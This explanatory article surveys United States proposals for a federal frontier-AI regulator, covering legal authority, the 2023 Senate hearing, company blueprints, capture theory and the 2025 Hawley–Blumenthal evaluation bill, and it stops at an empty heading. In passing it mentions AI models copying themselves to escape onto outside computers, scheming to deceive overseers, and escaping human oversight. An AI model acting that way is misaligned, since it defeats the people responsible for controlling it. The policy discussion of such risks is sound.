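# Proposals for a United States federal agency to oversee frontier AI

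## What a federal AI agency would be

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the few companies that build them. Since 2023, senators, AI companies, advocacy groups and White House officials have proposed a federal body to license, test or supervise these models. The proposals differ on what the body could forbid, who would run it and who would pay for it. None has become law. As of December 2026, the companies answer instead to a patchwork of older statutes, most of which Congress wrote for other purposes, and to informal requests from the White House.

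### Why frontier models in particular

Federal agencies already oversee many uses of AI. Bank regulators oversee banks that score borrowers with software, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews software that reads medical scans. The case for a separate regulator concerns the general models that such software can be built on, which neither the bank regulators nor the FDA has the job of examining. It starts from how few firms can build these models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from a liberal think tank, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, while Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are doing so in China. A regulator could keep track of each American firm on that list, which would be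 much harder for all the businesses that use AI. An American agency might control what the Chinese firms offer in the United States, but not how they train their models. Because "frontier" means level with the best models of the day, the models it covers keep changing, and a statute has to define the term with a fixed legal test.

The harms at issue are also unusual, and one of them, cyberattack, has already moved the government to act. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress summarizes, classes cyberattacks as misuse, along with help in making chemical, biological or radiological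 weapons. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, in which a system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot rein in.

In each of these cases most of the victims would be outsiders who never bought the product, and a lawsuit after the fact is a poor remedy for an epidemic. This is the usual argument for regulating in advance, and the companies' own precautions are not yet reliable enough to make regulation unnecessary. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The argument does not apply to every harm people fear from AI. For example, an agency could not prevent mass job losses by testing models, though the same safety report classes them as a systemic risk.

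### Why it takes an act of Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can require a department to set up a testing program, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model unless a statute already lets the government demand that.

A free-standing federal office, such as an AI agency, needs a head whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* notes that the executive branch itself accepts that a president generally cannot create such an office alone. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2017) likewise concluded that a president may create or abolish offices of his own making but may not reorganize the executive branch against an act of Congress. The agency would also need funding from Congress, because the Constitution bars spending from the Treasury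 without an appropriation and the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided.

Presidents can no longer assemble agencies by reorganization plan, as Richard Nixon did with the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and Jimmy Carter did with the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978. Congress granted presidents that power, on varying terms, between 1932 and 1984 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Reviving it would be of limited help, because Nixon's plan gathered existing programs from several departments, and no department has an AI licensing power for a new plan to transfer.

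President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which set up voluntary testing of frontier models, explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president had little choice, because the courts would have blocked a permit system that no statute authorized. A new president can also rescind a predecessor's orders. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

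### The powers a proposal can grant

"Regulating AI" can mean anything from keeping a register to switching a model off. The table lists these powers roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it means for a company | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and disclosure | It tells a public body what it is doing, without needing permission | Firms in defense-related industries answer Commerce Department surveys |
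| Incident reports | It reports serious failures after they happen | Makers of medical devices report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration |
| Audits | It opens its records or systems to an outside examiner | Independent accountants check the annual accounts of listed companies |
| Binding standards | It must meet rules that the agency writes, or face penalties | Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards |
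| Licensing | The law forbids the activity until the agency permits it, and the agency can withdraw its permission | Exporters need a license to ship certain sensitive goods abroad |
| Orders to stop | It must halt something already under way | The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 |

The largest step in the table is from standards to licensing. Under a standard, a carmaker can sell first and the government has to catch any violation, whereas a company that needs a license must satisfy the government first and bears the burden of any delay. A license that attaches to a product, so that a regulator must find the product acceptable before anyone may sell it, is usually called premarket approval. An order to stop can be less burdensome in practice, even though it is at the bottom of the table, because it places no burden on a firm that never receives one. But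 the agency has to know what a firm is doing before it can order it to stop, so this power depends on some form of disclosure.

A proposal also has to specify what the agency's power would apply to. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes three points of control: the chips, the creation of a model, and its dissemination. This choice matters as much as the strength of the power. A license to release a model comes too late if thieves have already copied it from the company's servers, while a license to train one requires officials to judge a system that does not exist yet.

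### Where the powers could sit

An independent commission is led by several members who serve fixed terms and usually come from both parties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, has five members with seven-year terms. Such commissions are called "independent" because Congress traditionally barred the president from dismissing their members at will.

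A new executive agency would have a single head whom the president chooses and may dismiss, as the Environmental Protection Agency does. One administrator can make decisions faster than five commissioners, and can also reverse them faster when a new president takes office.

Placing an office inside an existing department is the cheapest option, because the lawyers, budget staff and building are already there. The Commerce Department, for example, houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The drawback is that the office's director reports to a secretary with other responsibilities, which at Commerce include promoting American industry.

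The remaining option is a self-regulatory organization, a private body funded by an industry that makes and enforces rules for that industry under the supervision of a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. A private body can pay higher salaries than the civil service. It is also the option closest to the firms it oversees, which puts it at obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

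### What independence from the president now amounts to

Until the summer of 2026, the main attraction of a commission was its members' job security. The statute allowed the president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and so not really executive. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding the protection unconstitutional and overruling *Humphrey's*.

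The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who wields part of it must answer to that president, which means being removable at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court, and the Court counted all of that as executive. An AI commission that wrote safety standards or refused licenses would do the same kind of work. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court allowed that offices with no executive power might be treated differently, and it declined to say exactly where that power begins. A board that only studied incidents and published its findings might therefore keep members who are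 protected from at-will removal, but it could not compel companies to do anything.

Advocates of an independent AI agency might hope to copy the Federal Reserve's exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to leave in place an injunction that keeps Fed governor Lisa Cook in office, Ballotpedia reports. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", whereas Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow decision about Cook's right to argue her case. Neither reading would help a new agency much. The Fed's tradition goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, and an AI regulator would have no comparable history.

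Congress can still make it harder for an agency to act. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and a statute can require a commission to have a quorum or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such devices may slow an agency or stop it, and for frontier AI the effect would depend on the agency's powers. Without a quorum, a licensing commission could not approve new models, so none could lawfully be released, while a commission that only had the power to stop models could not use it. For an office inside a department, *Slaughter* did not settle whether a president may directly dismiss an official appointed by the department head.

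### Federal powers over frontier models in December 2026

No federal statute gives any agency a general power to license frontier models. LawAI's short answer in 2024 was that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI. A year later, the Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider. In September 2026, the headline of Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) accurately described the situation.

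Of the partial substitutes it listed, export control comes closest to a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that exporters need its permission to send abroad or to certain countries. It can also tell a single company, in what officials call an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction needs a license. "Export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States, which is how the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market for part of June 2026. A large gap in this power is that it generally does not cover software published for anyone to use, so a developer who releases a model openly may fall outside it.

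The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president collect information from industry and put government contracts ahead of private ones. Biden's 2023 order relied on it for its reporting rule. In a memorandum, LawAI judged the objections to that use legally dubious but conceded that open-ended peacetime reporting departed from earlier one-off industry surveys. Using the act to withhold chips from developers who fail to meet set conditions would go further and would be unprecedented. The act also expires unless Congress renews it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, it lapsed in October and November 2025 and was then extended only to September 2026, so using it in December would require another renewal.

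Other federal powers affect frontier companies indirectly. The FTC can pursue a developer that deceives consumers. The Defense Department can exclude a supplier as a security risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld its use of one such statute against Anthropic, but the statute governs what the military buys, not what a company may release. Testing by CAISI and under the June order depends on the companies' agreement. The Center for American Progress argues that this agreement is no longer freely given, because a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product will hesitate to refuse a request. That describes the pressure fairly, but such pressure comes without published criteria or a route of appeal. The administration had still not released its testing framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) examined it in mid-October.

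Measured against the table, the government has a licensing power that applies to exports, a reporting power that may lapse, and an improvised way of stopping some models. No general federal law requires a frontier developer to report an incident, admit an auditor or meet a safety standard. Members of the incoming Congress have shown interest in changing that, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president whose administration wants light regulation.

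## What AI companies have asked Congress for, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to give the government the power to license AI models, which it still lacks. By 2025 he was warning senators against requiring government approval before release, and in 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator that could test a model but not block its release. Critics had suspected from the start that AI companies wanted a regulator they could control. The companies' change of position complicates that suspicion but does not disprove it.

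### The hearing of May 16, 2023

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee called three witnesses: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each of them which rules they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. He would require models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require experts independent of both the company and the agency to check that a model met the standards.

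Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) asks for less than he supported at the hearing. It recommends "licensing or registration requirements" for the most capable models, so registration alone would have met the recommendation. It does not mention a new domestic agency, and it proposes that the government convene a broad range of experts and organizations to write the safety standards. The agency came up when Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether Altman would accept a body that could license his products. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic.

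He told Senator Jon Ossoff that computing power would be the easiest threshold for requiring a license, but that he preferred one based on capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or changing people's beliefs. Startups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for systems much more powerful than the models of 2023, so OpenAI's products at the time would not have needed a license.

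Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organization. He said existing agencies such as the FTC could help, but there were so many risks and so much to keep up with that the work needed a full-time body with its own technical staff. He proposed a safety review before a product reached about 100 million people, and the power to recall products. Because his threshold was based on audience size, it could have covered the chatbots already on the market, unlike Altman's. In *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his written answers that June, Marcus added that the companies should pay for the inspections.

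Montgomery opposed a new agency. In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane, and argued that the rules for those products depend on their use and hardly at all on the wrench. IBM wanted Congress to regulate the riskiest uses of AI, such as credit decisions and law enforcement, by requiring companies to assess the impact of their systems and test them for bias. Existing regulators would enforce the rules in their own fields. The following week she made the case at more length in an opinion article in The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She argued that a new agency would take years to build and would know nothing about railroads or cars. She wanted Congress to charter a center of expertise instead, which would advise the existing regulators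 and have no power over companies.

This approach works well for a credit-scoring program, which has one use and an obvious regulator, but badly for a general model. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Three years later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find flaws in every kind of software, and no single regulator covers all software. Montgomery made some concessions at the hearing. When Graham asked whether companies should need a license to produce such tools, she answered that some potentially should, and she agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine needing a specialized monitoring agency.

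### Microsoft's license for models and data centers

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, then OpenAI's most important investor, endorsed a new agency and proposed giving it more duties. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divides the industry into three layers. Existing law would govern applications, much as IBM wanted. A new agency would license "highly capable" models. Data center operators would also have obligations, and Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted the data centers licensed too. AI systems that controlled critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, could run only in licensed data centers, whose operators would be able to apply an emergency brake.

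Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the license in fairly mild terms. In remarks covered by GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, he said that a developer should tell the agency about its testing before deploying a model, and that the agency should define which models were powerful enough to need a license. Later that year, in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, he wrote that the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, a Senate plan for a licensing body, reflected many of the company's principles. Microsoft had a greater commercial interest than OpenAI in the licensing of data centers, because it rents them out and a license to operate them could have made it harder for smaller cloud companies to compete.

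### The turn against prior approval

OpenAI's support for regulation had weakened before Donald Trump returned to office. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo audits, but not to obtain a license. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle such matters.

Altman next testified in Congress on May 8, 2025, before a Senate Commerce Committee whose chairman, Ted Cruz, used his opening statement to denounce European-style regulation. According to the summary by Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. In the automated transcript on Coconote, however, he was asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process",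 and he answered, "I think that would be disastrous". He was condemning a government approval process that the questioner had already called heavy-handed, and did not say that companies should skip testing.

Even so, this was a reversal, because the license he had proposed in 2023 was a form of prior approval. Lima-Strong reports that he repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation that day. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, should write AI standards, he said he did not think the country needed it, though it could be helpful. Smith testified at the same hearing, and Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* quotes Cruz as saying that all four industry witnesses agreed a heavy-handed approach would be disastrous.

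The change of mood in Washington explains at least part of this. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, describes the lawmakers as largely friendly and the hearing as being about the race with China. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with his audience. If so, his 2023 testimony warrants the same skepticism, since lawmakers then wanted to hear about regulation.

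### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its most detailed proposal for a federal law. The law would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a permanent institution. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safety measures but could not approve or block a model, so the developer would decide whether to release it. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The law would also set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

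Other bodies would hold the remaining powers. Private auditors would check each large developer once a year, and private assessors certified by CAISI would examine what pre-release tests can miss, such as models that a company uses only internally. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Congress would take its basic rules from laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then override state laws on the same risks.

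Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the text provision by provision. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission works in practice like a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule. The deadline makes this worse, because companies would be least constrained when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. Her criticism is strongest for catastrophic risks, the blueprint's main concern. For lesser harms, publicity and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough, and OpenAI's design prevents a single official from deciding what the public may use.

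### Anthropic's two positions

Eight days later Anthropic published a stricter framework. According to Khan, it proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block a model that failed or reverse its release.

The bill Anthropic then circulated in Congress was more cautious. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a license. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

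Anthropic's bill would require the government to convince a judge, whereas a license puts the burden on the developer. The government could lose even if the danger was catastrophic, because it might not be able to show that the danger was imminent. A model that might help someone make a pathogen next year would be a difficult case. One advantage of the court requirement is that the president cannot dismiss a federal judge, which matters more after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

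The absence of a license for evaluators is harder to defend, because an evaluator with no license to lose has less reason to report results its client won't like. ArcaMax's 2023 commentary *How can Congress regulate AI?* recommended that the government license auditors instead of AI companies, since industry might gain undue influence over a new agency.

The table covers the plans from OpenAI, IBM, Microsoft and Anthropic. In 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed another design, an industry-funded regulator similar to FINRA.

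| Plan | Who examines the model or its use | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 (Altman's oral testimony) | A new agency and independent auditors | The agency, by refusing or revoking a license |
| IBM, May 2023 | The company, which assesses its own high-risk uses | No general authority; existing regulators police uses in their fields |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | The developer, which reports its tests to a new agency | The agency, through its licenses |
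| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, auditors and certified private assessors | The developer alone |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A testing regime similar to aviation's | The government |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Evaluators who need no license | A court, at the government's request |

### The theory of regulatory capture

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley was skeptical of creating an agency. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that he would rather let injured people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade, but he agreed that capture was a danger.

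The classic account of regulatory capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), an article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler started from the fact that a government can do things no company can do for itself, such as forbidding others to enter a market, which is worth a great deal to the firms already there. The cost is spread over millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to learn about the issue or organize against it. The firms are few and have much at stake, so they can offer politicians money and votes. Stigler concluded that industries as a rule get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit.

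He tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers used more trucks, and where railroads hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since Congress created the board in 1938.

A license for frontier AI could also burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance cost every licensed developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. Altman acknowledged the problem at the hearing, when he warned against burdens that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. Marcus called the result a kind of greenwashing, in which the government appears to act but only keeps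 small companies out.

Companies can also influence an agency through its technical rules, which few outsiders understand well enough to debate. OpenAI's blueprint directs CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Developers would also supply their own measurements. Khan points out that whoever defines this benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral statute could rest on standards that the industry had largely written. She considers this a more durable source of influence than the statute itself. Congress would also have difficulty noticing it, because the law would read the same whether the tests were strict or lenient.

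The third channel is the revolving door between a regulator and its industry. An official who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate to offend it, and a former employee may share its assumptions without expecting any reward. At the hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job, but that OpenAI would be happy to recommend people. Khan notes that a frontier evaluator could hardly avoid hiring from the companies, because few people elsewhere have the expertise. OpenAI's blueprint encourages temporary tours of duty in government but does not mention conflicts of interest.

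### What the evidence shows about AI companies

There is still little research on industry influence over AI policy. For the most direct study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy and what capture would look like. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige, and seven mentioned its influence over the media.

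These numbers show how many experts raised each channel, not how often it changes a policy, and 17 interviews are too few to represent the whole field. The study's most useful finding is that the experts worried mainly about companies obtaining no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. They were less concerned about a licensing cartel of the kind that Stigler's airlines enjoyed.

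Counts of lobbying organizations are similarly limited, since they can show that many sides are lobbying heavily but not which ones succeed. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found that more than 450 organizations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before.

A better test is to compare a company's public statements with what it sought when a specific law was under consideration. In June 2023 TIME reported, based on documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to make the European Union's AI Act less strict. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. Together with its opposition to SB 1047 and Altman's testimony in 2025, this suggests that OpenAI was more comfortable with the general idea of regulation than with particular bills.

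The record fits poorly with the claim that the companies asked for licensing to lock out their rivals. If that had been their aim, they would likely have pressed for a license when senators offered to write one, and kept pressing afterwards. But OpenAI came to oppose prior approval, and the bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would leave the government to go to court. One possible reason is that a license protects an established company only if the company receives it promptly, and a company that releases several models a year would have to apply repeatedly. Another is that an American license would not stop Chinese developers from improving their models.

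Firms can also use capture to make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture." The companies' behavior since 2024 looks more like this. The clearest example is their interest in overriding state law. California's SB 53 is already in force, while the federal tests that OpenAI wants to add to such laws do not exist yet. OpenAI says Congress should preempt the states once the federal framework is in place. Khan warns that if Congress acts before the tests are ready, companies could escape the state rules years before a working federal system replaced them. That gap would benefit an established developer more than most licenses would.

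### Replies to the capture argument

Some of the danger depends on how the agency is designed. An agency can bar its staff from owning shares in AI companies, keep staff who came from an AI company away from that company's models, and make officials wait before they take a job in the industry. Khan also recommends that the public body publish its test methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Other agencies have similar rules, but the drawbacks are unusually large in frontier AI. A researcher may have to give up valuable stock as well as a large salary to join the government, and a long waiting period could put off the people the agency needs. Recusal is more practical because there are about five frontier developers, so an official who has to stay away from one can still work on the other four, provided that he or she no longer has a financial stake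 in the outcome.

Exemptions for small developers answer a different part of the objection. If the license applies only above a high threshold, an ordinary startup never has to deal with the agency. The difficulty comes when a startup reaches the threshold. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. The cost is probably a smaller obstacle than the delay. Altman told Booker that few companies would ever train true frontier models because of the resources required, and a company that can afford the computers can usually afford an audit. Delay could hurt it more, especially if the officials handling its application came from its competitors. A statutory deadline would help, as long as missing it did not automatically allow the model's release.

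The remaining reply is that doing nothing also suits the incumbents, because without a regulator the largest companies write their own safety rules and decide whether they have kept them. Senator Dick Durbin made a related point in 2023 when he said that Congress had shielded online platforms from liability to give a young industry time to develop, and that he was not happy with the result for social media. Companies can also be close to the government without an agency. In September 2026, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman had called the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". His interviewer was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

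## Two bipartisan Senate frameworks and the bills that followed

Two bipartisan groups of senators have written plans for federal oversight of frontier AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a licensing body in September 2023. Two years later they introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would test models but could not reject them. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower license in April 2024, and by December they had followed it with a bill to create a Commerce Department office that could forbid a model's release. Both groups dropped the license from their bills, and neither bill has become law.

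### Blumenthal and Hawley's one-page framework

Senator Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee that questioned Altman, Marcus and Montgomery in May 2023, and Senator Hawley was its senior Republican. Less than four months later, they published a one-page plan titled "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". The first of its five parts is a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

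Companies would have to register with that body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, the senators' example, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The first category would have covered OpenAI immediately, although Altman had told the subcommittee that the license he proposed was for much more powerful systems. The second could include models far from the frontier, because even a small, cheap face-matching program can lead the police to arrest the wrong person. The senators thus combined IBM's focus on risky uses with Altman's focus on powerful models.

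A license would require the developer to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting adverse incidents. The senators did not describe these programs further. All four are continuing activities, so the license looks more like an airline's operating certificate than the approval of a new drug. The developer would show that it has a working safety system, and the oversight body could check this by auditing applicants.

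The senators also suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the federal body. This idea has become more important since *Trump v. Slaughter* because the president cannot dismiss state officials. Companies would dislike it because one state could sue over conduct the federal body had accepted. Injured people could also sue, and AI companies could not invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Hawley, who in May had preferred lawsuits to an agency, now endorsed both.

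The framework addresses regulatory capture in one sentence, which would subject the body's staff to "strong conflict of interest rules". It sets no waiting period before an official may join an AI company and does not mention shareholdings. The body would also keep a public database of models and incidents, and report on economic effects such as changes in employment.

### What the framework left open

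The central passage would require companies to "register" with the oversight body, but the next sentence sets out "licensing requirements", and licensing is a very different power from registration. The senators probably wanted licensing, because the four conditions make sense only for a license. But they did not say on what grounds the body could refuse or revoke one.

They also did not settle whether a company would need one license covering all its models or a separate license for each. Under the second approach, a developer releasing ten models in a year would have to apply ten times.

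CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security, argued that the government must first define safety, responsibility and harm before it can license AI developers. It offered its work on a database of past AI incidents as a starting point. Such a database can help describe familiar harms but is less useful for dangers that have not yet caused an incident. Under the framework, a developer could run an excellent testing program, discover something alarming and still have no rule on whether it could go ahead.

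Blumenthal and Hawley also did not say where the body would sit. "Independent" might have meant a commission, a new agency or an office with some distance from the industry. Two other pairs of senators were more specific, but their bills were mainly about digital platforms, and neither passed. Michael Bennet and Peter Welch's Digital Platform Commission Act, from May 2023, would have created a five-member commission with special rules for the most important platforms. Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren's Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, from July 2023, would have required the dominant platforms to hold a federal license. Either commission could have regulated AI through the platforms that used it, but the bills dealt mostly with matters such as competition and privacy, and an AI company with no large platform could have escaped the strictest rules.

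In the week of the May hearing, before any licensing bill had been introduced, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that a license to build AI products would hinder competition through compliance costs and help China catch up. The argument about costs applies better to the framework's high-risk uses than to its general models, because many small companies make software for such uses and the framework does not exempt them.

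CSET noted news reports that the framework would become a bill. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals, dates the framework to September 7, 2023, and lists it as not enacted. The bill the two senators eventually wrote was much narrower.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover only AI systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would exclude facial recognition and most other specialized software. The Energy Department would have 90 days to establish an evaluation program. Every developer of a covered system would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training,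 which anyone would need to copy it). Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these requirements, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The program would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. It also covers a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which is hard to test for in a laboratory because the effect on jobs depends on how thousands of employers use the model. Read literally, the definition of loss of control includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, even a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one.

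Much of the testing would be classified. The department would use red teams, with skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies, to attack systems as hostile users would. It would arrange independent assessments where feasible and give each developer a formal report on the risks it found.

The bill bars developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the program, but it sets no standard that the model must meet. A developer could therefore release a model even if it received a very poor report.

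That may understate the department's power, because the bill neither defines taking part nor sets a deadline for the tests. An energy secretary who wanted to delay a release could insist that a developer has not taken part until the tests are finished, and then run them slowly. The ban also has no effective date of its own, so it would seem to apply from enactment, up to 90 days before there is a program to join.

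Companies could keep using a risky model internally, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving someone outside the company access. The duty to take part in the bill's program begins earlier, when a developer takes steps to start a training run. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that at a hearing Hawley held on September 30, 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. The program could carry out such evaluations, since it can ask for the materials early, but the bill doesn't require it to.

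Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would have to cover:

- the test results, including any signs that systems can copy themselves, deceive their operators or automate AI research;
- recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements;
- ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically;
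- how the rules could keep up as the technology improves;
- whether oversight needs a new office, a new agency or more money;
- the chance that systems will escape human oversight or approach superintelligence, and the government's options if they do.

The senators in effect handed the questions they had left open in 2023 to the Energy Department. A good argument for this order is that Congress would know more about the models before it designed a regulator for them. But the first plan would arrive about nine months after the deadline for opening the program, Congress would then have to pass another law, and the program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

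The bill leaves out the 2023 framework's conflict-of-interest rules, role for state attorneys general, right for injured people to sue and public database. In September 2026, Hawley announced a separate bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

### Supporters and critics of the Energy Department bill

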